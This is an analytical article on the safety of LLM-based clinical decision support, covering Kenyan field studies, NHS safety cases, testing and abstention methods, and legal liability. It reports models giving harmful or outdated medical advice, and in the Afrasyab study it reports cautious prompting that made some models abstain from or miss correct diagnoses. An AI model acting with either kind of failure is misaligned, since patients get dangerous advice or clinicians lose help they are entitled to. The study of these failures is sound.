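Three studies of the tool are easy to confuse. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the advice of an early version. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians' errors with and without a later version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later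 randomised trial.

| | Safety review | Error study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Size | 1,469 records | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| How clinicians got advice | By pressing a button | From a later version | Automatically, as they wrote notes |
| Main measure | Harmful advice and its adoption | Errors in diagnosis and treatment | Treatment failure within 14 days |

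The safety review covered July to September 2024, when clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Kenyan physicians assessed a sample of the consultations in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed type of advice. They judged 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) to contain potentially harmful recommendations, with major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (54 responses) and failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis (37).

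Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Sivanathan and colleagues report 59%, probably because they added two rounded percentages. They also call the study prospective, but the physicians reviewed existing records.

The physicians rated 1,455 of the responses (99%) as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. Only 14 were not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses were rated as in line with them. A general recommendation can follow a guideline and still be wrong for the patient, or omit a diagnosis the clinician should have considered.

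"Harmful" and "adopted" are looser terms than they sound. Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the cases with major concerns after the study and found that many were matters of judgement. One reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In some of the 67 cases, the clinician may therefore have kept an existing mistake that the tool failed to flag, which is still a failure of review but different from accepting a new error from the tool.

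Penda's own quality team found no adverse outcomes in follow-up records and incident reports, but those sources could miss a patient who got worse and went elsewhere. There were also only 67 adopted recommendations. Even if such recommendations injured someone 1 time in 23 on average, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no injuries among 67.

In 118 cases, clinicians also used the tool's advice to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes. In another 362, they left a risk in place despite helpful guidance from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice and 58% of harmful advice.

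The comparison is uneven because a clinician had to change the notes to benefit from good advice, whereas harmful advice that agreed with the original notes would appear in the final version even if the clinician changed nothing. Still, review works as a safeguard only if clinicians reject bad advice more often than good advice, and the study provides no evidence that they did.

The clinicians also had little help checking the advice, because the tool retrieved no documents and couldn't show them the passage behind a recommendation. The 58% therefore reflects how well they reviewed advice using mainly their own knowledge, and citations might have improved that figure.

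### Fewer errors, but no clear change in outcomes

Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean that more patients recover.

The randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 and measured patient outcomes. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which now displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

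Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio for failure of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a substantial relative benefit to a slight harm. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

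The two groups had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these decisions clinically justified.

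Overreliance can't explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions. Only 82 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of them involved advice that the panel considered safe. In most of those cases, the clinician probably ignored good advice or followed only part of it.

Clinicians may ignore good advice partly because the tool has also given them bad advice. Penda's clinicians told other researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when its answers didn't fit local conditions, for instance when it suggested a drug they couldn't get. Such answers make clinicians more sceptical in general but don't help them tell which recommendation is wrong.

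The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This could mean that the tool was quick to use or that clinicians gave its advice little attention.

### Members of the public

Patients using a chatbot at home have less knowledge to check its answers against. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an Oxford-led randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The trial tested three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, with 1,298 members of the public. Given well-prepared case descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios. When people described the problem to a model in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and they did no better than a control group without AI.

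This failure differed from the one in Kenya. The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but people didn't always include it in their final decision. The models also failed to ask for missing details. Their medical knowledge was adequate, so a better citation would have fixed only part of the problem. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

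Sivanathan and colleagues cite another randomised study, of 13,917 people, in which AI systems that interviewed the user systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than systems that let the user lead the conversation. The interviewing systems' lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same dialogue.

The US exemption doesn't cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA considers such software a device, though other policies determine whether the agency enforces the rules against a particular product. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still focuses on tools for professionals.

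### What a citation must show, and how quickly

An 11-minute consultation has to include the history, the examination, the decision and the notes. At two minutes per reference, a clinician might check one or two sources, far fewer than the 33 that OpenEvidence gave on average in the citation audit. A citation is therefore useful as a safeguard only if it lets the clinician answer four questions in about two minutes:

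- Does the cited passage recommend this action, and under what conditions?
- Is it the current version, with no retraction or replacement?
- Does it apply to this patient, and which patient facts are missing?
- Does another current guideline recommend something different?

The allowance of two minutes per patient is rough, since none of these studies measured how long a proper check takes. Even two minutes would add an hour of work at 30 patients a day.

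In the blood pressure example, the answer could quote one sentence from each guideline, with dates and links to the exact passages, next to the patient's reading of 134. It could also list missing facts that might change the decision, such as earlier readings. A doctor could check this within two minutes and then decide with the patient whether to start the drug or wait.

Doctors need the most help from the system with the last question, because a doctor who opens only guideline A won't see that guideline B contradicts it. The system has to search for opposing guidance and show what it finds. If it finds none, it should list the collections it searched, so that the doctor doesn't mistake a narrow search for agreement among experts.

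It is still unknown whether citations of this kind would make clinicians less likely to follow harmful advice. None of the Kenyan studies compared advice with and without sources. Citations could make clinicians more likely to follow harmful advice if they took a citation as proof that someone had already checked the answer. To find out, a developer would have to observe clinicians working at their normal pace and count how many faulty recommendations they reject.

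Doctors have less than two minutes to make some decisions. A doctor whose patient's blood pressure is collapsing from sepsis can't stop to compare guidelines on fluids, even if the model's answer cites them clearly, so the hospital has to check the sources and test the system beforehand.

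## Testing, abstention and safety cases

A hospital that tests a system before clinicians use it must decide what the tests need to show and what to do if a later test fails. In England's National Health Service (NHS), a document called a safety case sets out these decisions. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for release.

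### The NHS standards

Two NHS standards cover clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician responsible for the process. Staff record possible sources of harm and the measures that reduce them in a hazard log, which the safety case draws on. The manufacturer assesses the product first and shares its findings with the hospital, which then assesses how it will set up and use the product. The hospital's assessment is especially important for a RAG system, because the hospital may add documents that the manufacturer has never seen.

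NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions of the two standards as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. All 11 focus groups in the review named the governance of AI as a gap. The directory entry for DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists it as active and gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on revising both standards.

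According to the review, care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions. This is more precise than the general guide, which describes compliance as mandatory. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers. Future revisions will probably use those powers.

A tool that recommends doses would probably also count as a medical device. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2026), treats AI note-taking tools as devices if their makers intend them to support diagnosis or treatment, and the same reasoning seems to apply to dosing tools. More rules may follow. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that in September the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in health care, including staged authorisation and closer monitoring after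 release.

### A medication adviser for adult wards

Suppose a hospital wants a RAG system that answers doctors' and pharmacists' questions about medicines for adults on general wards. (The system and its numbers are an illustration.)

The safety case starts by stating the intended use. The adviser answers questions about doses, interactions and monitoring. It searches only the hospital's prescribing guidance, official drug labels and current national guidelines, and it can read the patient's weight, allergies and kidney tests. It doesn't cover children, pregnancy, chemotherapy or emergencies that leave no time to check a source.

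Staff then look for hazards by asking "what if?" about each function. For example, the adviser might find the usual enoxaparin dose but not the lower one for severe kidney impairment. Staff would log the hazard (a full dose for a patient who clears the drug slowly) and the possible harm (serious bleeding). They would also log a control, such as software that gives no dose without a recent kidney test, and the remaining risk that the patient's kidney function has worsened since the test.

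The main claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the adviser's answers could cause serious harm if a clinician followed them. The table lists that claim with four others about parts of the process.

| Part | Claim | Evidence before release | Condition for suspending the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The passage that decides the answer is missing from the results less than 1% of the time | No misses in 300 questions with known passages | A repeat test after an update finds more than 1% missing |
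| Source validity | Fewer than 1% of answers rely on a withdrawn or replaced document | No such answers in 300 tests with outdated documents planted in the corpus | The record of recalls and replacements is more than a day old |
| Support for claims | Fewer than 1% of answers give a dose or condition that differs from the cited passage | Pharmacists check 300 answers and find none | An audit finds a dose that its source does not give |
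| Recommendation | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers could cause serious harm | No such answers in 3,000 independent tests | One confirmed case of serious harm, until staff find the cause |
| Human use | Clinicians reject at least 90% of faulty recommendations | Simulated ward work with planted faults | Prescription reviews show clinicians following advice they should have rejected |

Success in the first three rows doesn't prove the fourth, because a grounded answer can still be unsafe. The hospital shouldn't multiply the last two rows to claim that only 1 in 10,000 answers will cause harm, because clinicians may spot planted faults more easily than the adviser's real errors.

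An ISO specification (2025) includes assumptions and context among the parts of a safety case. One assumption here is that the laboratory system sends kidney results to the adviser promptly. If that link fails, the argument no longer holds, even though the adviser has not changed. The hospital also needs a substitute, such as an on-call pharmacist, because switching off a tool that staff rely on carries its own risk.

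### Testing each part

Researchers rarely produce the evidence that most rows of this table require. The next table uses figures from Zhao and colleagues' review of 157 health-care RAG studies. The categories overlap.

| Part | What the studies tested | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieved passages, separately from the answer | 29.9% |
| Sources and citations | Whether sources exist, are accurate and support the answer | 7.6% |
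| Support for claims | Single claims, sentences or citations | 14.0% |
| Conflicting evidence | How the system handles contradictions | 5.7% |
| Recommendation | A formal measure of safety | 28.7% |
| Human use | Any test in or near clinical work | 10.8% |

A retrieval test needs questions for which experts have already marked the right passages. Recall is the proportion of those passages that the system finds, and precision is the proportion of its results that are relevant. Recall matters more for the adviser, since a model can ignore an irrelevant passage but can't use one it never received, such as a kidney warning. To find out how many errors come from retrieval, testers can give the model the right passages directly. If 12 of 100 answers are wrong with ordinary retrieval and 4 are wrong with the right passages supplied, retrieval accounts for roughly 8 of the errors.

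To test source validity, staff can plant retracted papers, outdated drug labels and invented studies in a copy of the corpus. They should also include old documents that are still valid, or a system could pass by rejecting everything more than a few years old. The review has no separate category for whether sources are current, so the 7.6% figure doesn't show how many studies checked for outdated sources.

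Testing whether cited sources support an answer requires checking each claim, which the audit of OpenEvidence's references did not do. The check should cover conditions such as "only if kidney function is normal".

Reviewers assess the recommendation itself by comparing it with the facts about the patient. Their judgements also need testing, but only 26 of the 94 studies with human reviewers reported how well the reviewers agreed with one another. Another 41 studies used a language model as a judge, and only 15 of those took any measure against bias.

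A test of how people use a system's advice has to count both accepting faulty advice and rejecting sound advice. If it counted only the first mistake, clinicians who ignored all the advice would get a perfect score. Only two studies in the review followed a system prospectively in clinical care, and three monitored one in routine use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hospitals track versions after release, repeat the retrieval and evidence tests periodically, and plan how to return to an earlier version. They note that nobody has validated these suggestions as a checklist.

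### Severe errors and omissions

NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, distinguishes errors by how much harm they could do. Specialists judged the potential harm of each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, in 100 real cases where primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Across 31 models, advice that could cause severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases.

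In NOHARM, a test cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, most of the models' errors were omissions. The test can detect omissions because specialists rated the possible actions beforehand, including those a model might leave out. The hospital could do the same by having pharmacists list the necessary steps for each test question before they see the adviser's answer. For a patient starting warfarin, the list would include blood tests to check how well the drug is working.

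Safety scores on NOHARM correlated only moderately with scores on general AI and medical knowledge tests, so a manufacturer's exam results can't replace the fourth row of the safety case.

### Correct diagnoses without full evidence

Most tests give the model every relevant fact about the patient. In practice, a doctor may ask about a dose without mentioning kidney disease, and the model has to notice what is missing. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this is by giving 15 models, mostly small or from 2025 and earlier, 468 cases in two forms. In one form, the model read the complete record. In the other, it started with basic details and the patient's main complaint, and had to request the history, examination findings and test results.

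Exact diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points when the models had to ask for evidence. A second score, which measured whether the model had gathered and cited all the key findings for and against its diagnosis, fell by 24.36 points. Many cases went straight from fully correct to wrong, so the models often didn't become more cautious when they had less information.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.4% of the diagnoses right in the second form but had complete evidence in only 42.5% of cases. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model reached a correct diagnosis without full evidence in about 7% of cases. That figure is a minimum, because some of the cases with complete evidence may have had a wrong diagnosis. Eight of the 15 models scored higher on evidence than on accuracy, so they sometimes gathered everything they needed and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

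The hospital should score the medication adviser's recommended dose separately from whether it asked for the evidence it needed. A test could withhold the patient's kidney result until the adviser asks for it. If the adviser recommends the right dose without asking, it should fail, since it would have given the same dose to a patient with failing kidneys.

### Coverage and harm among answered questions

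When the adviser lacks a fact it needs, it can ask for it or abstain. Two numbers describe how well abstention works. If clinicians ask N questions, the adviser answers A of them, and H of those answers are harmful, then

coverage = A / N

harm rate among answered questions = H / A

Multiplying coverage by the harm rate among answered questions gives H / N, the rate of harmful answers per question asked. Suppose an adviser answers all of 1,000 questions and 30 answers are harmful. A new version answers 600, and 9 are harmful. Coverage has fallen from 100% to 60%, and the harm rate among answered questions has halved from 3.0% to 1.5%. Harmful answers per question asked have fallen further, from 3.0% to 0.9%, partly because the new version answers fewer questions.

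An adviser that never answers scores zero on both harm measures. The safety case therefore has to set a minimum share of questions that the adviser must answer, and staff have to check what happens to the 400 questions it leaves unanswered. Abstention does little harm if a pharmacist answers them within minutes, but at night, with nobody on call, a doctor may have to guess.

### Prompts that ask whether the evidence is sufficient

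The simplest way to encourage abstention is to ask for it in the prompt. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this on existing sets of medical questions; no patients or clinicians used the answers. Its prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, judge whether this was enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. Four models each answered 300 questions twice, once with this prompt and once with an ordinary one, for 1,200 pairs of answers. The researcher had removed relevant details from many of the questions.

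The main measure was unsafe overconfidence, meaning a definite answer based on insufficient or contradictory evidence, with no statement of uncertainty or request for the missing information. The prompt cut the rate of such answers from 49.3% to 24.7% when scored by the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, but by only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same pairs.

Afrasyab also tested prompts with the same headings but different instructions about abstention. The judge rated 37.7% of answers unsafe when the prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged abstention, 22.9% when it encouraged abstention, and 79.8% when it demanded a definite answer. Because the headings were the same, they cannot explain these differences, which indicates that the instructions changed what the models wrote.

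GPT-5.4-nano judged far too many answers unsafe. It disagreed with Claude, the other judge, on 1,162 answers and was the stricter of the two on all but 15. Two doctors, who didn't know what either judge had decided, reviewed a sample of these disagreements and sided with Claude on all 46 they could assess. Afrasyab excluded a third doctor's ratings because they looked automatically generated. In diagnostic cases with complete information, where doctors usually want a definite answer, GPT-5.4-nano also judged that 64.0% of the answers produced with an ordinary prompt were unsafe.

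On cases with complete information, caution also reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% and raised abstentions from 12.7% to 46.4%. The effect varied greatly by model.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary prompt | Unsafe answers, special prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
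| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |

The simple average of the last column is a fall of about 19 points, so the overall fall of 30 points probably reflects a larger share of Gemini cases. A single model judged these diagnoses, and no doctor has checked its judgments. Even so, adding this prompt could make a hospital's Gemini-based adviser nearly useless, while one based on GPT-5.5 might get only slightly worse.

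In one part of the experiment, Afrasyab added a finding that contradicted the rest of the case, such as a pathology report with the opposite result. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 19.3 points according to GPT-5.4-nano, but by 5.5 points according to Claude. The prompt may therefore help only a little when evidence conflicts, and the experiment did not test conflicts between retrieved documents.

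### Telling a model what errors cost

Telling a model to be careful doesn't specify how much caution the hospital wants. In the emergency-triage study, Yamin and colleagues instead told models, in ordinary language, how much more or less serious it was to miss an emergency than to refer a patient needlessly, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. By the threshold formula, a model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11 when the ratio is 10:1, and above 10 in 11 when it is 1:10.

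In separate queries that did not mention costs, the models estimated the probability of an emergency. The researchers could compare these estimates with the recommendations, calculate the cost ratio that best explained a model's behaviour, and check whether it matched the one they had requested.

Most GPT and DeepSeek models, when they reasoned before answering, closely followed the prompt's ratio for how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. Claude models moved in the right direction but by less than requested. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off hardly adjusted to the ratio. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models behaved as though a missed emergency was worse than a needless referral, but how much worse varied with the model and its reasoning setting. A hospital that leaves the ratio out of the prompt relies on the model's default,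 which an update could change.

The medication adviser's safety case should therefore state a ratio, for example that giving a harmful dose is 50 times as serious as calling a pharmacist needlessly. The hospital can put the ratio in the prompt or, if the model follows instructions poorly, use the ratio and locally reviewed cases to set a cut-off.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2022, sets a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Applying it to the adviser takes five steps.

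1. Collect n calibration questions like those the adviser will receive. Run the adviser on all of them, and have experts mark each answer as harmful or not.
2. Give each answer a score, with higher meaning safer. Confidence would do, as would the conflict-aware score, as long as the hospital fixed the scoring method using other data.
3. For each possible cut-off λ, count h(λ), the number of harmful answers that score at least λ. Clinicians would see these answers, and the adviser would withhold everything below the cut-off.
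4. Choose the lowest λ for which (h(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers per question asked.
5. Answer new questions only when the score is at least λ.

The added 1 in step 4 allows for the worst case, in which the next question gets a harmful answer that passes the cut-off. Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration questions and sets α at 1%.

| Cut-off λ | Questions answered | Harmful answers shown | (h + 1) / 1,000 |
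|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 850 | 31 | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 700 | 16 | 1.7% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 3 | 0.4% |

If these are the only options, the hospital chooses 0.80. The method then guarantees that, on average, no more than 1% of all new questions, answered or not, will receive a harmful answer. Among the 600 calibration questions that were answered, 9 received a harmful answer, or 1.5%. The method can't control this second rate in the same simple way, because raising the cut-off can remove a larger share of the safe answers than of the harmful ones, which increases the rate.

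The guarantee also applies only to all questions taken together, so the 1% could be made up almost entirely of patients with kidney disease, who would then face a much higher rate.

The guarantee's most important condition is that new questions, documents and answers come from the same source as the calibration set, so that shuffling them all together would make no difference. Changing the corpus breaks this condition. Suppose an update adds an outdated label, and 2% of questions now retrieve it and get a harmful answer with a score above 0.80. The rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to about 3%, but the cut-off stays at 0.80 and the method gives no warning.

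Freezing the corpus would not solve the problem, because answers that experts marked as safe may become harmful when a new guideline replaces an old one, even though every file and score stays the same. The hospital should recalibrate with newly marked answers after each substantial change to the corpus, the model or the guidelines. After an urgent drug recall, the hospital can't wait for 999 new answers, so the adviser should abstain on questions about that drug until the hospital has retested the system.

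### Three thousand tests with no harmful errors

The safety case claims a rate of serious harm below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests with no harmful answers support a claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%, and a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 such tests. If one harmful answer turns up, the hospital needs about 4,750 tests in total, with no other harmful answers, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. It also can't correct the fault and repeat the same 3,000 questions, because the developers have now adjusted the system to those questions.

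Conformal risk control can target a limit of 1 in 1,000 with only 999 calibration questions, if none of the answers shown is harmful. It needs fewer questions than the 3/n rule because its guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence about one system.

At five minutes per answer, pharmacists would need 250 hours to review 3,000 answers. A model judge could screen the answers first, but its errors would weaken any safety claim based on the review. In a set that Afrasyab selected to contain a larger share of unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six that most of the doctors considered unsafe. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 61% to 100%. If it catches only 61%, finding no real harm after screening 3,000 answers would only support a claim that the rate of harm is below about 1.6 in 1,000. The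 judge also flagged 45% of safe answers, so pharmacists would still have about 1,350 to read.

The tests must also be independent. The triage study's main analysis had 64 emergencies, but these were only four cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For a model that caught all 64, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 5% if the versions were independent, but 53% if each case counted only once. The right bound is somewhere in between and depends on how similarly the model treats versions of the same case. Likewise, testing a model on 3,000 rewordings of one enoxaparin question would provide very little evidence about its answers on other drugs.

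### Why conflicts need their own sample

A random sample of real questions will include few in which the documents conflict. If conflicts affect 0.5% of questions, 3,000 tests will include about 15. Even if none of those 15 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers to such questions could be as high as 18%. That would add only 0.9 harmful answers per 1,000 questions overall, so the adviser could meet its overall limit while giving harmful answers to nearly one in five questions with conflicting documents.

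The hospital should therefore test conflicts separately. If the system had no failures on 300 conflicts, the upper limit on its failure rate for conflicts would fall to 1%. Collecting 300 from ordinary use would take about 60,000 questions, so pharmacists would have to build most of them from recalls, replaced labels and pairs of guidelines that disagree. They should report the result separately. An overall rate would have to weight the two samples by how often conflicts occur in ordinary use, because pooling them would greatly overrepresent conflicts.

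This sample needs several kinds of conflict between documents, with each pair shown in both orders. An adviser may reject an invented study but follow an outdated drug label, or give the right answer only when the better document comes first. Where two current guidelines disagree for good reasons, pharmacists would grade the adviser on whether it reported both, not on whether it chose a particular dose.

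## Who answers for advice drawn from conflicting sources

A wrong answer can reach a patient even after a hospital has tested its system on conflicting guidelines. Several organisations will have contributed to that answer, and each can point to another's part in it.

### One patient, two guidelines

Suppose a medical society's 2021 guideline recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for every adult with a certain irregular heartbeat. In 2025 the society replaces the guideline and recommends half the dose for patients over 80, who bleed more easily. A hospital uses a RAG tool that a vendor built on another company's language model. Hospital staff added the 2025 guideline to the tool's corpus but left the 2021 version in.

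A doctor asks the tool about a man of 84. It retrieves both guidelines, recommends the full dose and links only to the 2021 version. The doctor opens the link, finds the dose there and prescribes it. Two weeks later the patient has a bleed in the brain that leaves him disabled. (The case is fictional.)

The society had left the old guideline on its website without a notice on each page. The vendor's software ranked passages by similarity without using their dates. The model's answer followed one document and didn't mention the other. The hospital hadn't cleaned up its corpus, and the doctor hadn't looked for a newer version.

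### Blame, discipline and lawsuits

The word "responsible" covers moral blame, professional discipline and at least two kinds of lawsuit, and the doctor could face some of these without the others.

People usually assign moral blame only to someone who could have known about a danger and done something about it. The doctor may deserve little blame because she checked the source she had. An engineer who noticed that the tool ignored dates and told nobody may deserve a lot of blame, even if the matter never reaches court.

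Professional duties come with a licence or a regulated role. A medical board can discipline a doctor for careless prescribing even if the patient recovers, and a broker owes suitability duties to clients. A language model has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

Negligence is a civil claim for compensation. The patient has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken, and thereby caused his injury.

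Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. Under strict product liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. The difference can be small in practice, because American courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible, which is much like asking whether the maker was careful.

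Under either kind of claim, the patient must show that the extra dose probably caused the bleed. Suppose 6 in 100 patients like him have a serious bleed on the full dose and 2 in 100 on the half dose. The share of full-dose bleeds that the extra drug explains is

(6 − 2) / 6 = 67%

That is above the 50% that civil courts usually require. If the half dose reduced bleeding only to 4 in 100, the share would be 33%, and the claim could fail even though everyone agreed the advice was out of date. Courts also treat such averages with caution and would want evidence about this patient, such as his blood tests.

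### Claims against the five parties

The table gives the main claim against each party under the general approach of American and English law. Details vary by jurisdiction.

| Party | What the patient would have to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline publisher | It owed patients a duty to mark the 2021 version as replaced | It published general information and had already issued the correction |
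| Model developer | The model was defective, or carelessly designed, because it conceals conflicts in its documents | It supplied a general component, and the vendor chose how to use it |
| Tool vendor | A safer design, such as a check for newer versions, was feasible and would have prevented the injury | The hospital controlled the corpus, and a doctor was supposed to review each answer |
| Hospital | It maintained or tested the tool carelessly, or it answers for a careless doctor it employs | It followed accepted practice and relied on the vendor's assurances |
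| Doctor | A reasonable doctor would have known of the 2025 guideline or looked for it | The cited source was genuine and the tool hid the newer one |

The claim against the publisher is probably the weakest. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software which fails to produce its intended result might resemble the charts. A tool that returns a dose for a particular patient is arguably closer to a chart than to an encyclopaedia.

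The model developer can argue that a company that supplies a sound component isn't liable for someone else's badly designed product. The dispute would then be over whether the component was sound. Published tests such as those by Luo and colleagues had already documented undisclosed conflicts, so the developer could hardly call the problem unforeseeable. It could reply that the vendor had read the same research and could have added a check.

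The vendor made most of the decisions that mattered, including the decision to rank by similarity alone. Its best defence may come from drug cases, in which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. That defence is weak here because the tool left out the one fact the doctor needed. Meeting the FDA's criteria for exempt software would not be enough either, because those criteria determine whether the agency regulates a product, not whether a patient can sue. A contract might require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses, but the patient never signed it and can still sue the vendor.

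A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American doctors are independent contractors, for whom the hospital's liability is less certain, so the patient would also sue over the hospital's own conduct. Evidence of careful testing in the safety case would support the hospital, but a hazard log that listed outdated guidelines without a control for them would support the patient.

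Timing may decide whether the doctor is liable. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and whether that practice withstands logical scrutiny. Many careful doctors might still have been prescribing the full dose three weeks after the new guideline appeared, but far fewer would have been a year later.

A court can hold several parties liable at once. Suppose it sets damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 40% to the vendor and 10% to the doctor. Where the law makes each party liable for the whole sum, the patient can collect all of it from the hospital, which then has to recover the vendor's and doctor's shares. Many American states restrict this rule. Where each party owes only its own share and the vendor has gone bankrupt, the patient could lose $400,000.

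### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, rejected an argument similar to one a hospital might make, that the tool gave the bad advice and the hospital did not. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to the tribunal.

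Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

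This was also a case of conflicting sources. The correct rule was one click away, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have found it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

The hospital in the scenario could not easily deny responsibility for its tool's advice after a decision like this. But small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and a court could expect more of a doctor than of Moffatt, a customer with no professional duty to check what the chatbot said. The decision also did not settle whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from the company that supplied the chatbot.

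### Whether responsibility falls between the parties

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does if that person could predict and control it. As systems learn from data and become harder to understand, designers and operators lose that control, so a machine can cause harm for which nobody is clearly answerable.

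*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies this to language models that give advice. The user feels that a knowledgeable counsellor is helping, but the model has no intentions and cannot be held to account. Responsibility is spread among designers, service providers, regulators and the user. The paper adds that it is practically impossible to explain precisely what caused a model to produce a particular sequence of words. In the hospital case, no engineer wrote a rule to prefer the 2021 guideline, and perhaps nobody can explain why the model preferred it.

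The argument is fairly persuasive about moral blame for a single answer but less so about law, because negligence doesn't require anyone to predict the exact answer. The vendor only had to foresee that a tool that ignores dates would sometimes give outdated advice, and that this could injure a patient. Strict product liability doesn't require fault. Hospitals also answer for employees whose decisions they can't fully explain or predict.

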